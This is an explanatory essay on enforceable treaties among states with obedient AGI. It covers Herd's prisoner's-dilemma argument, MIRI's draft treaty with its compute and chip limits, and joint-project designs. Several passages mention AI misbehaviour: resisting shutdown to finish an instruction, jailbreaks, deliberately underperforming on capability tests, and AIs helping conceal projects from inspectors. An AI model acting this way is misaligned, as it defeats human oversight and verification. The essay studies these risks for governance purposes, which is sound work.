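# Enforceable agreements among states that each control obedient AGI

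## Background: rival states, obedient AGI and the case for a treaty

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work about as well as a capable human, or better. An obedient AGI, also called instruction-following or intent-aligned AGI, aims to follow the instructions of the person or body that controls it. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns systems that escape human control. Obedient AGI is assumed not to do this, but a government that controls one can order it to find a way to permanently overpower every rival, and each rival with its own AGI can do the same. The main proposals for restraining all these governments at once are treaties, jointly run AI projects and agreed limits on AI development.

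### What obedience means, and why it may come first

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Seth Herd, 2024) compares an obedient AGI to a good employee. A good employee told to raise sales of one product does not do so by wrecking sales of another, because the boss would probably mind. If told to open a European division, the employee presents plans before spending the budget. Following instructions in this way would be an obedient AGI's central aim. It would act on what its controllers say and mean, check with them before doing anything drastic, and remain open to further instructions, including an instruction to stop.

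The usual alternative to obedient AGI is value-aligned AGI, which acts on its own judgement of what is good for people in general. It might refuse an order to attack another country, whereas an obedient AGI would check the details and carry out the order.

Herd expects obedient AGI to come first partly because it looks easier to build. Its makers don't have to settle ethics before switching it on. They can question it, tell it to report honestly on itself and correct it while it is still weak, provided that it takes months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond that. In a later post, he adds that people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. This reason seems stronger than the technical one, since it would still apply if value alignment turned out to be just as easy.

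In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd judges obedience harder to achieve than he had thought, though probably still easier than value alignment, and he now considers it even more likely that developers will try it. Developers already train models for several aims at once: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. A system with those mixed aims might disobey at a critical moment. A system that puts finishing its last instruction above everything else has a reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown would leave the job undone. An outsider could also give the AI orders by using "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Obedience would therefore be a matter of degree in practice, and a state might breach a treaty because its AI did something no official had ordered.

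### Herd's argument that obedience leads to attack

In August 2024, Herd explained in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* why a world of obedient AGIs might still end in extinction or permanent dictatorship.

He assumes that the first AGIs will obey their controllers, who could in principle use them immediately for a "pivotal act", an early decisive move that stops anyone else from building AGI. He doubts that they would. If AI improves fairly gradually, the first AGI will be too weak to disable all the world's computers at once. It would instead have to break into rival projects, sabotage them and then watch for new ones, which could fail or start a nuclear war. The people in charge might also lack the nerve.

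Without a pivotal act, AGI spreads to more and more controllers. Before long these systems can improve their own design, with each version better than the last at producing the next (recursive self-improvement). Any controller can then tell an AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, make itself smarter and work out an attack that will succeed. A head start compounds, so whoever begins first probably wins. In the discussion beneath the post, Herd adds that decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the controller who moves first is likely to be among the worst.

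Two days after posting, he revised his view on whether the first group to hold AGI would have the nerve to attempt a pivotal act. He now thought the logic was so obvious that the group would probably attempt one, even at considerable risk. This would do little to reassure a rival state, which would have trouble telling such an act from an ordinary attack.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Herd likens the situation to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players. The two-player version is easier to follow, and its usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Here they represent how well each state does, depending on whether each holds back or orders its AGI to attack. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff.

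| | State B holds back | State B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State B holds back, State A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by attacking. If State B attacks, State A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by attacking. State A therefore does better by attacking whatever State B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for State B. Both attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

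Only the order of the payoffs matters here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains: the lone attacker does best, then come mutual restraint, mutual attack and lone restraint. The argument also requires very little knowledge. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so a state gains nothing here from better intelligence about the other side's intentions. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, were interested in games whose players cannot make binding agreements. A treaty is an attempt to drop that assumption. (Repeated play changes the reasoning as well, because players can punish one another later, but a state that has lost for good gets no later round.)

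An attack becomes more likely as more states control AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that each controller has a 2 per cent chance of ordering an attack in any year, independently of the others. The chance of a year without an attack is then 96 per cent with two controllers, 83 per cent with nine and 36 per cent with fifty. Real controllers would be watching each other, and fear might well raise each one's chance of attacking above 2 per cent.

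### Does the table fit?

The whole argument depends on the value of 5, which reflects the claim that a state gains more from a surprise attack than from peace. Readers of Herd's post disputed this claim on two grounds.

One commenter saw a contradiction in claiming both that an early pivotal act is too hard and that the first attacker would later win, since a successful attack would imply that the early act was feasible too. Herd answered that an act can be feasible but so bloody that responsible people put it off, and that delay makes it bloodier. That resolves the contradiction, but the argument now depends as much on the temperament of whoever is in charge as on the technology.

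Another commenter questioned whether attack has the advantage, since defenders also have AGI, can grow their resources just as fast, and together start with far more than one defector. Herd replied that the defector starts growing first, and that releasing a great deal of energy is easier than building something that survives it. He also conceded that nobody knows whether attack or defense has the advantage. A third participant considered this the decisive question and was astonished to find almost no literature on it.

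If the sceptics are right that an attack is a bad gamble, the 5 in the table becomes a 2. Holding back is now the best answer to a rival that holds back (3 against 2), while attacking is still the best answer to a rival that attacks (1 against 0). Peace and war are both stable, and each side mostly needs confidence that the other will hold back. An agreement can try to turn the first game into this one by reducing the gain from a breach and giving each side evidence that the other is keeping its word. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) finds something similar in a formal model of a pause between two AI powers. Cooperation can hold as long as each country's gain from the deal at least covers the cost of monitoring closely enough to make cheating unattractive, but both countries may still race. Because the model's payoffs are assumed, it shows that such a deal is coherent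 but not whether one is likely.

### Herd's concessions

Herd thinks the world could survive for a time with a handful of superhuman AIs controlled by a few governments, and he does not claim that disaster follows in every case. Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison, since nine states have them and the standoff has held so far. But AGI might allow a victory without mutual destruction, and it might spread much further.

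He hopes for a collective moratorium. The first people to work with a superhuman AGI would see the danger, halt its further development and spread, share the benefits widely enough to win other governments' support, and use their AGIs to enforce the halt with as little force as possible. This would give them time to solve value alignment. The plan lacks detail, and commenters under the post raise the obvious objection that signatories would defect.

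*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (Herd, March 2025) argues that governments will probably take control of AGI once they see it as a source of national power, and that existing American law already seems to let the US government do so. The United States and China could then keep AGI from everyone else, much as the United States and the Soviet Union backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would offer a share of the new wealth to states that cooperated, and use AI-aided surveillance and hacking against those that did not. Two months later, Herd's post on the problems of instruction-following called early government control the only realistic way he could see to limit the spread of AGI. He acknowledges that it would make the race between governments more hostile and concentrate power dangerously.

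A non-proliferation pact of this sort limits how many states have AGI, but it does not resolve the rivalry between the two that still have it, and no higher authority can restrain them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that a government can monitor a company that is becoming too powerful and, if necessary, take it over by force, whereas a government's own AGI project faces no such check at home. Only other states could restrain that project, so the two leading holders would need an agreement that binds them as well as everyone else.

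### Training, weights, FLOP and chips

Any such agreement has to refer to physical or countable things, so a few technical terms are unavoidable.

Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of data and practice problems through a computer, which gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who copies the file containing them and has suitable computers can use the model.

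Inference means running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, without changing its weights. Training happens in large, expensive bursts, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the system. An obedient AGI carries out an order during inference, possibly long after the last training run has ended, so a treaty limited to monitoring training could miss it.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a figure of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The measure is useful, but as methods improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model.

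AI chips are the specialised processors that do this arithmetic. Because chip models differ in performance, analysts often convert a stock of them into "H100-equivalents", after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and frontier development needs thousands of chips. The chip supply chain is also concentrated. Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI treaty start with the chips because thousands of them need buildings and a lot of electricity, whereas weights and code fit on a portable drive.

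In late 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that AI had gone within five years from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions and, by some companies' own account, writing a substantial part of those companies' code. Given that pace, their description is better read as a minimum for what AI can do today. They place most frontier development in the United States and China, and guess that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan's 2026 model also has a six-month gap between leader and follower, but that gap is a scenario input, not a measurement.

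### What an agreement needs

An agreement among states will hold only if it has a rule, a way to check compliance, a response to violations and a reason for states to stay in.

The rule has to forbid something that an outsider could in principle observe. "No party shall seek a decisive advantage" doesn't meet this requirement, because a state could break it by typing a sentence to a machine. Scher and colleagues instead restrict the size of training runs, large collections of chips outside monitored sites, and some kinds of research. But they mainly worry about superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at every cognitive task) that nobody can control. With obedient AGI, the danger is what its controller orders it to do. Limits on building more capable systems address only part of that danger, because a state could keep to all of them and still misuse the systems it already has.

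Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions on AI and possibly billions more on deceiving inspectors. It therefore sets a demanding target, such as making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Obedient AI makes the inspectors' work harder because any verification scheme relies partly on people, and Scher and colleagues include interviews and whistleblowers among their methods. A secret project staffed by obedient AIs would have far fewer people who might talk, and the AIs would work diligently to help hide it.

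Even perfect inspection does not deter cheating unless a penalty follows. In the payoff table, a state scores 2 points more by attacking a restrained rival than by showing restraint. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and the other parties then impose a loss of *L*, the expected loss outweighs that gain only when *q* × *L* is greater than 2. A penalty of 4 points therefore deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above one half.

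The penalty must also arrive in time, since a state that has already won can ignore it. Breakout time is the time a party needs, once it starts to cheat, to gain an advantage the others cannot reverse. The others must detect the breach, agree on a response and carry it out within that time. If inspectors need four months to confirm a breach and governments need another five to decide and act, the response takes nine months. That is soon enough if breakout time is twelve months, but three months too late if it is six. Gan uses a similar idea, the "response window", which is the time a country has to act on a secret advance. In his model, the window shrinks as computing power accumulates during a pause.

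The remaining requirement is that each party continues to prefer the agreement to leaving it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) regards the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent. START had detailed technical requirements and sophisticated verification. The United States and Russia extended its eventual successor, New START, by five years shortly before it was due to expire, but Russia suspended its participation during the extension, alleging American violations. The treaty's inspection rights could not keep Russia in. An AI agreement would have to offer its members something they would lose by leaving, such as a share of the wealth that AGI produces or protection from a rival's AGI. The offer would have to remain attractive even to a state that believed it was about to pull ahead.

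## Setting a limit on AI development

A treaty could limit at least five things: the computation used to train a model, the chips a state holds, what a finished model can do in tests, research that improves AI, and how a state uses AI. With obedient AGI, the limits that address the danger most directly are mostly the hardest to check.

| What the treaty limits | How well it tracks the danger | How easily others can check it |
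|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly well before AGI exists, poorly afterwards | Fairly easily, because large runs need thousands of chips |
| Chip holdings | Fairly well: chips determine how much AI work a state can do, though not what kind | Easily for big data centres, with difficulty for small ones |
| Tested capabilities | Well, if the tests are honest and complete | Only after training, and only with access to the model |
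| Research | Fairly well, since new methods can replace computation | With difficulty |
| Uses, such as attacks on another state's networks | Very well | Hardly at all until the attack comes |

Most existing AI rules that set a threshold base it on training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons: accepted ways of measuring it exist, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the data centre's operator can confirm the figure. But different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and the amount is a poor guide to how people will use the model. The report advises against relying on training compute alone. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

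Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and after training a dangerous model may already exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also rejects tests as the main threshold because they can't cover every risk of a new system. Obedience adds another problem, since a government that wants its AGI to pass as a weaker system can tell it to do badly on the test.

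A limit on how states use AI would directly prohibit the dangerous acts, but it would be hard to enforce. For instance, two governments could promise not to be the first to use AI to attack each other's power grids or banks. Outsiders cannot see a government give the order, and a victim may need months to identify the attacker.

### The training thresholds

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft agreement in November 2025, and it appeared in a conference volume in July 2026. Its fifteen articles limit training, chips and research together, with capability tests used mainly to decide when those limits need changing.

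Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must first give an international technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can order a pause if the model starts to look dangerous. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal, with exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

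Models that predate the agreement get a separate rule. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people using these models, so they propose a limit of 10²³ FLOP on each further training run on an old model, aimed at preventing substantial improvements.

The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is well below what companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, requiring the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better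 algorithms will get more out of each FLOP. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the draft was in progress, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog.

### Sixteen chips

A cap on training runs would do little if a state could train on chips that nobody knew about. Each party therefore has 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, and must update a register of those chips at least every 90 days. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection, or work together on one job. Smaller collections may stay unmonitored as long as nobody connects or moves them to evade the rule.

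Sixteen H100 chips could perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP of training in a year. This assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about right for 16-bit numbers, and that training achieves 40 per cent of that speed. The cluster then does 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
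| Start of monitoring | 10²² | 18 days |
| Ceiling for further training of an old model | 10²³ | 6 months |
| Ceiling for a new model | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| GPT-4-scale run | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 100 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of the permitted size would take two years to complete the 10²⁴ FLOP training run. They assume that the chips run at 50 per cent of full speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. On those assumptions, a GPT-4-scale run would still take about forty years, so a single cluster of that size poses little threat as long as training methods stay roughly the same.

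The legal limit is 16 chips, but a rival is protected only against clusters large enough for it to detect. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to locate, aren't sure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. At the speed and efficiency assumed in the table, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month and GPT-4 scale in about nineteen months. Protection would still depend on detection if the legal limit were lowered to eight chips, which the draft contemplates.

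### The research ban

Even with limits on computation, researchers could find ways to get more from it, so the agreement also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for spreading a training run across many small sites, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" research, which no party may fund, teach, publish or assist. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

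Governments have done similar things before. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even someone outside government. Scher points out that the Supreme Court has never made a final ruling on whether this is constitutional.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that Washington and Beijing could agree on which research to allow, and asks whether the louder president would win. The approved list of methods reduces this problem for runs above 10²² FLOP, where inspectors can compare the code with the list, but not for research done with pen and paper or on a few chips.

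Checking compliance is harder still. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. Scher still calls this one of the plan's weak points, and adds that counting people works only while people do the research. With obedient AGI, a government could give the banned project to its AIs, and inspectors would have to establish that no copy of any capable model, anywhere in the country, was working on AI research.

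### The council and the technical body

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its initial members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. It appoints a Director-General for four years to run the technical body, which keeps the registers, reviews training runs and proposes new thresholds. Either member can veto the body's actions. In an emergency the Director-General can tighten a threshold alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both members accept it.

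Requiring both American and Chinese consent makes it easy to stop a training run but hard to tighten the rules. A monitored run can proceed only if inspectors from both countries approve it, even if the developer is French or Indian. Tightening a threshold also requires both governments to agree, so the looser rule stays in place if they don't. If a discovery made runs of 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous and one of the two powers was better placed to exploit it, that power could block a tighter threshold.

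The council must also approve each challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site, by consensus, so either power can refuse an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence-based checks and by requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied a book by two MIRI researchers, had the same training thresholds and 16-chip limit but a different council. It had fifteen members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A simple majority could order an inspection, so no single power could have blocked an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because it reflects who has power over AI and can act faster. The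 two governments seem more likely to sign the later version, but it also seems more likely that one of them would cheat under it.

### States outside the agreement

Only parties to the agreement may own or operate AI chips in potentially significant quantities. Sales of chips or chip-making equipment to anyone else are refused by default. Non-members could still rent monitored computing from data centres in member states, though the draft includes the option of cutting off this access too. The agreement's penalties also apply to states that never signed it.

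This gives small and medium-sized states a strong reason to join, since AI chips typically last only a few years and a state without new ones falls behind. It puts less pressure on a holdout that makes its own chips. Because a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave, the draft is more cautious about factories than about chips, and both council members must consent to any sale of chip-making equipment between members.

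Taiwan's participation matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, but China would not accept Taiwan as a state party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into those facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

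### The 2023 compute-cap treaty

Two years before the MIRI draft, Miotti (2023) published a shorter treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, developed with Akash Wasil. It has the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and a lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers must show that they follow safety rules. All parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. An international agency would eventually take over these reviews, but the treaty only commits its members to negotiate one.

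The text leaves out much of what makes the later agreement verifiable. Parties report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate a procedure for outside inspection, but there is no ceiling on unmonitored clusters. The text defines "algorithmic improvement" but has no article restricting it. It also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now mostly train with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so on a literal reading a very large training run might not count at all. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

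Miotti's 2023 treaty is much stricter about existing models than the MIRI agreement, which lets them run. The treaty prohibits possessing and using systems above the ceiling, as well as developing them, and it bans human-level AI regardless of how much computation went into it. A state that already had an obedient AGI would have to give it up. Banning possession is the right aim when rival governments both have AGI, but a government can copy the weights before deleting them in front of witnesses, and no inspector can prove that no copies remain.

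### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues acknowledge their plan's drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades. The United States would lose its lead. Inspections might expose sensitive information, companies and financial markets would suffer, and governments would acquire powers that an authoritarian could abuse.

They answer concerns about lost benefits by saying that people could keep using today's AI and that narrow systems could keep improving. This is a real concession, but it would do little for someone whose disease only a better general system would have cured. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction outweighs such losses.

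The loss of the American lead is a bigger obstacle with obedient AGI than in MIRI's argument. Scher observes that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control kills its owner too. If leaders believe this, neither side has much to gain from cheating, and a treaty mainly has to reassure each side that the other understands the danger. An obedient AGI gives its owner an advantage without killing them, so each state is again tempted to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The agreement's checks and penalties then have to deter a much stronger temptation than they were designed for.

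To protect developers' secrets, the draft requires supervision when inspectors examine code and data at the training site, and forbids them to remove data or storage devices. But the technical body must share everything it learns with the United States and China. The earlier version required the inspecting agency to keep details of declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. A developer in a third country would reasonably prefer the earlier version, and a Chinese or American developer might too.

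Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central control of chips and surveillance of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence might have unrivalled power, with perhaps one to ten people in charge. The comparison is fair for obedient AI. But if governments already have AGI when they sign, concern about concentrated power also counts against the treaty, because it would give the few people who control that AGI new powers over private researchers.

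Some critics would rather stop later, when the danger is clearer. The reply is that a later treaty would be harder to enforce, because there would be more chips and secret facilities to find, and models that are dangerous simply to run. Others think the draft is too lenient, because a state that keeps its chips could break out quickly. Scher and colleagues say that destroying chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but they judge that monitoring can work and that the chips are too useful to destroy. Their confidence in monitoring rests more on optimism than on evidence, because inspectors have never tried anything like it.

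Another complaint is that the agreement has no exit plan. It sets conditions for relaxing the limits, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse, but includes no test for deciding when a party has met them. Either government could keep the halt going indefinitely by refusing to agree.

The political objection is that these proposals are too far from what governments want. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that a similar plan, *A Narrow Path* by the campaign group ControlAI, would struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. The same criticism applies to the MIRI draft's proposal that governments protect citizens who report secret projects to foreigners and let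 those citizens leave the country.

### What a cap leaves open

A training cap does not make an existing AGI less capable or less obedient. Herd expects a controller to prepare an attack in several steps, of which the MIRI limits would mainly hamper self-improvement. The other steps involve running the AGI (inference) rather than training it, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute-threshold regimes it reviewed addresses inference.

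The 16-chip cluster would need a century to train GPT-4, but it could run a model of that general size today, legally and without monitoring. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so a model with 100 billion active weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster could in principle produce 32,000 tokens a second. Practical systems fall well short of this, but even a tenth of that rate is faster than a thousand people could type.

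Owners can also make an existing model more useful without a large training run. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, or run it many times and keep the best result. They can also adapt it to a task with extra training, which typically takes under 1 per cent of the original run's computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The MIRI ceiling for further training, 10²³ FLOP, is 0.5 per cent of a GPT-4-scale run. That much training might well be enough to make a model better at breaking into computers, although above 10²² FLOP the inspectors would at least see the training data.

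Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their limit would be in the wrong place once dangerous models exist, because controls would then have to cover inference as well as training and be more invasive. They write that existing AIs did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference as of August 2025, a judgement now more than a year old in a fast-moving field. Even with those added controls, their definition of "dangerous AI activities" covers only activities that raise the risk of somebody creating superintelligence. A government that told its existing AGI to plan the capture of a rival's military networks would not, by giving that order, break any of the fifteen articles.

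The agreement's limit on chips constrains existing AGI more than its other limits do, because every running copy needs hardware. The council may cap the annual production of AI chips, and the technical body can require a data centre to switch off if inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. A state with fewer chips can run fewer copies of its AGI and must plan, research and attack more slowly. But if two rival states cut their chips by the same percentage, a state that started with twice as many as its rival would still have twice as many AGIs following its orders.

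## Developing AGI in a joint project

Under a cap, each government still has sole command of whatever AGI its chips can run. In a joint project, rival states would instead build one AGI together, give up their separate programmes and outlaw AGI development everywhere else. No member could order an attack alone, provided the project has the only AGI and its members share control of it.

### Two precedents: the Baruch Plan and Intelsat

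The United States made a comparable offer about nuclear weapons in June 1946, when no other country had them. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, asked the new UN Atomic Energy Commission to create an international authority with "managerial control or ownership" of all dangerous nuclear activities (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). The authority would have run everything from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and countries would have needed its licence even for harmless work. Baruch expected this to make inspection fairly simple (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Any enrichment plant under national control would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to work out what it was for.

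Baruch also wanted automatic punishment that no great power could veto. Delegates told one another in private that this was unrealistic, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, a report from that month. The Soviet Union objected to much more than the veto clause. According to a 1949 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, it complained that the plan delayed abolishing the bomb until after a series of slow and difficult steps, and that the authority would be a trust dominated by the United States. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky added that international ownership denied the sovereignty of states and would let the authority paralyse a country's economic development.

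The Baruch Plan might have failed even if it had been better drafted. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949. Still, the complaint about the plan's timing would apply to AGI too. If one state is ahead, the others will want to know whether it will give up its lead before or after they open their laboratories.

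Intelsat, which ran a global system of communications satellites, was much more successful. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a return and free access to the technology. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent from its partners.

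Intelsat covered the globe by 1969 and had a near-monopoly for more than a decade. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted American control partly because the first agreement was temporary. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Intelsat later lost much of its business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War ended, the United States had much less reason to support Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

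Intelsat has two weaknesses as a model for rivals, though. The Soviet Union was not among its founders and launched a competing system in 1971. The members' armed forces also had their own satellites, so no member had to trust Intelsat with its national defence, whereas states that gave up their separate AGI programmes would have to trust the joint project with theirs.

### Four designs

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is the current design that most resembles Baruch's authority. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI, and a ban on training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP anywhere else. The institution's site would be cut off from the internet and located somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. Researchers would first try to make models of roughly GPT-4's ability provably safe,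 and would stop if they failed. *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a global compute cap so that its researchers would not be in a race. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify a voting rule or assess political feasibility.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) proposes that European countries and Canada spend €30–35 billion over three years on trustworthy general-purpose AI, through a joint project named after the European particle physics laboratory. Microsoft planned to spend more than twice that on infrastructure in 2025 alone. National representatives would set the project's strategy and leave daily decisions to its management. Members would not have to stop anything they were already doing, so the project would add another competitor to the race.

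Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. China could join later. Private companies would build the AGI under contract. The founders would split the key to the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Each founder's leaders would have access to a kill switch for the data centres.

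The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) goes furthest in pooling hardware. An international organisation would gather most advanced chips in a few monitored places, where states would use the joint AI for approved purposes. Both training and inference would need approval. The strategy builds on the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that states will deter each other from bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Under MSADS, a group of perhaps 30 per cent of members could switch off the chips. The sites would be in remote areas so that, as a last resort, a single state could bomb them without killing many people.

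| Design | Members | Site | Ownership and votes | Separate programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states | One neutral, isolated facility | International body, no voting rule given | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| CERN for AI | EU and close partners | Central hub with separate computing centres | Public body, supermajority for strategic decisions | Allowed |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine allied founders, then others | Half the computing in the US, half in other founder states | Shareholders, with 52% of votes for the US | Need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP |
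| MSADS | Any willing states, ideally including the US and China | A few remote sites | International organisation, with more votes needed for harsher measures | Illegal above an adjustable limit |

Only MAGIC and MSADS aim to combine American and Chinese development from the start. Other recent designs are also for allies. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses an American-led partnership, while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) is a plan for mid-sized economies to pool their computing power and compete with the leaders. Such an alliance can restrain its members, but an excluded rival would face a larger opponent. Forethought accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

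### Whose instructions would it follow?

Suppose five states build one obedient AGI, each holds a key, and the AGI carries out an order only if enough keys approve it.

If three of the five keys are enough to command the AGI, any three members can order it to disable the armed forces of the other two. There are ten possible groups of three, and every member has to worry about being left out of the one that forms. The two targets could try to win over one of the plotters with a better offer, but only if they hear of the plot in time.

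If all five keys are required, nobody can use the AGI against a member, because that member would have to approve the order. But any member can also block any order, including an urgent security repair, or demand concessions in return for its consent. The last column below assumes that each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing an order that the project needs.

| Keys needed | Members the rest can act against | Members needed to block an order | Chance that a necessary order fails |
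|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 2 | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 1 | 41% |

Even the three-key rule is a large improvement on separate AGIs. If each of five states had its own AGI and an independent 10 per cent chance of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 41 per cent. If an attack required at least three of them to be willing at the same time, the chance would be 0.9 per cent. The true figure would be higher because plotters would recruit one another, but they would also have to keep the plot secret across three governments.

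A treaty could set different thresholds for different orders: three keys for ordinary work, five for anything that could harm a member, and one or two to make the AGI stop. The 30 per cent rule in MSADS would require two of five members. A low threshold for stopping could let a member blackmail the others, for example by halting medical research until it got its way, but a wrongful stop usually does less damage than a wrongful attack.

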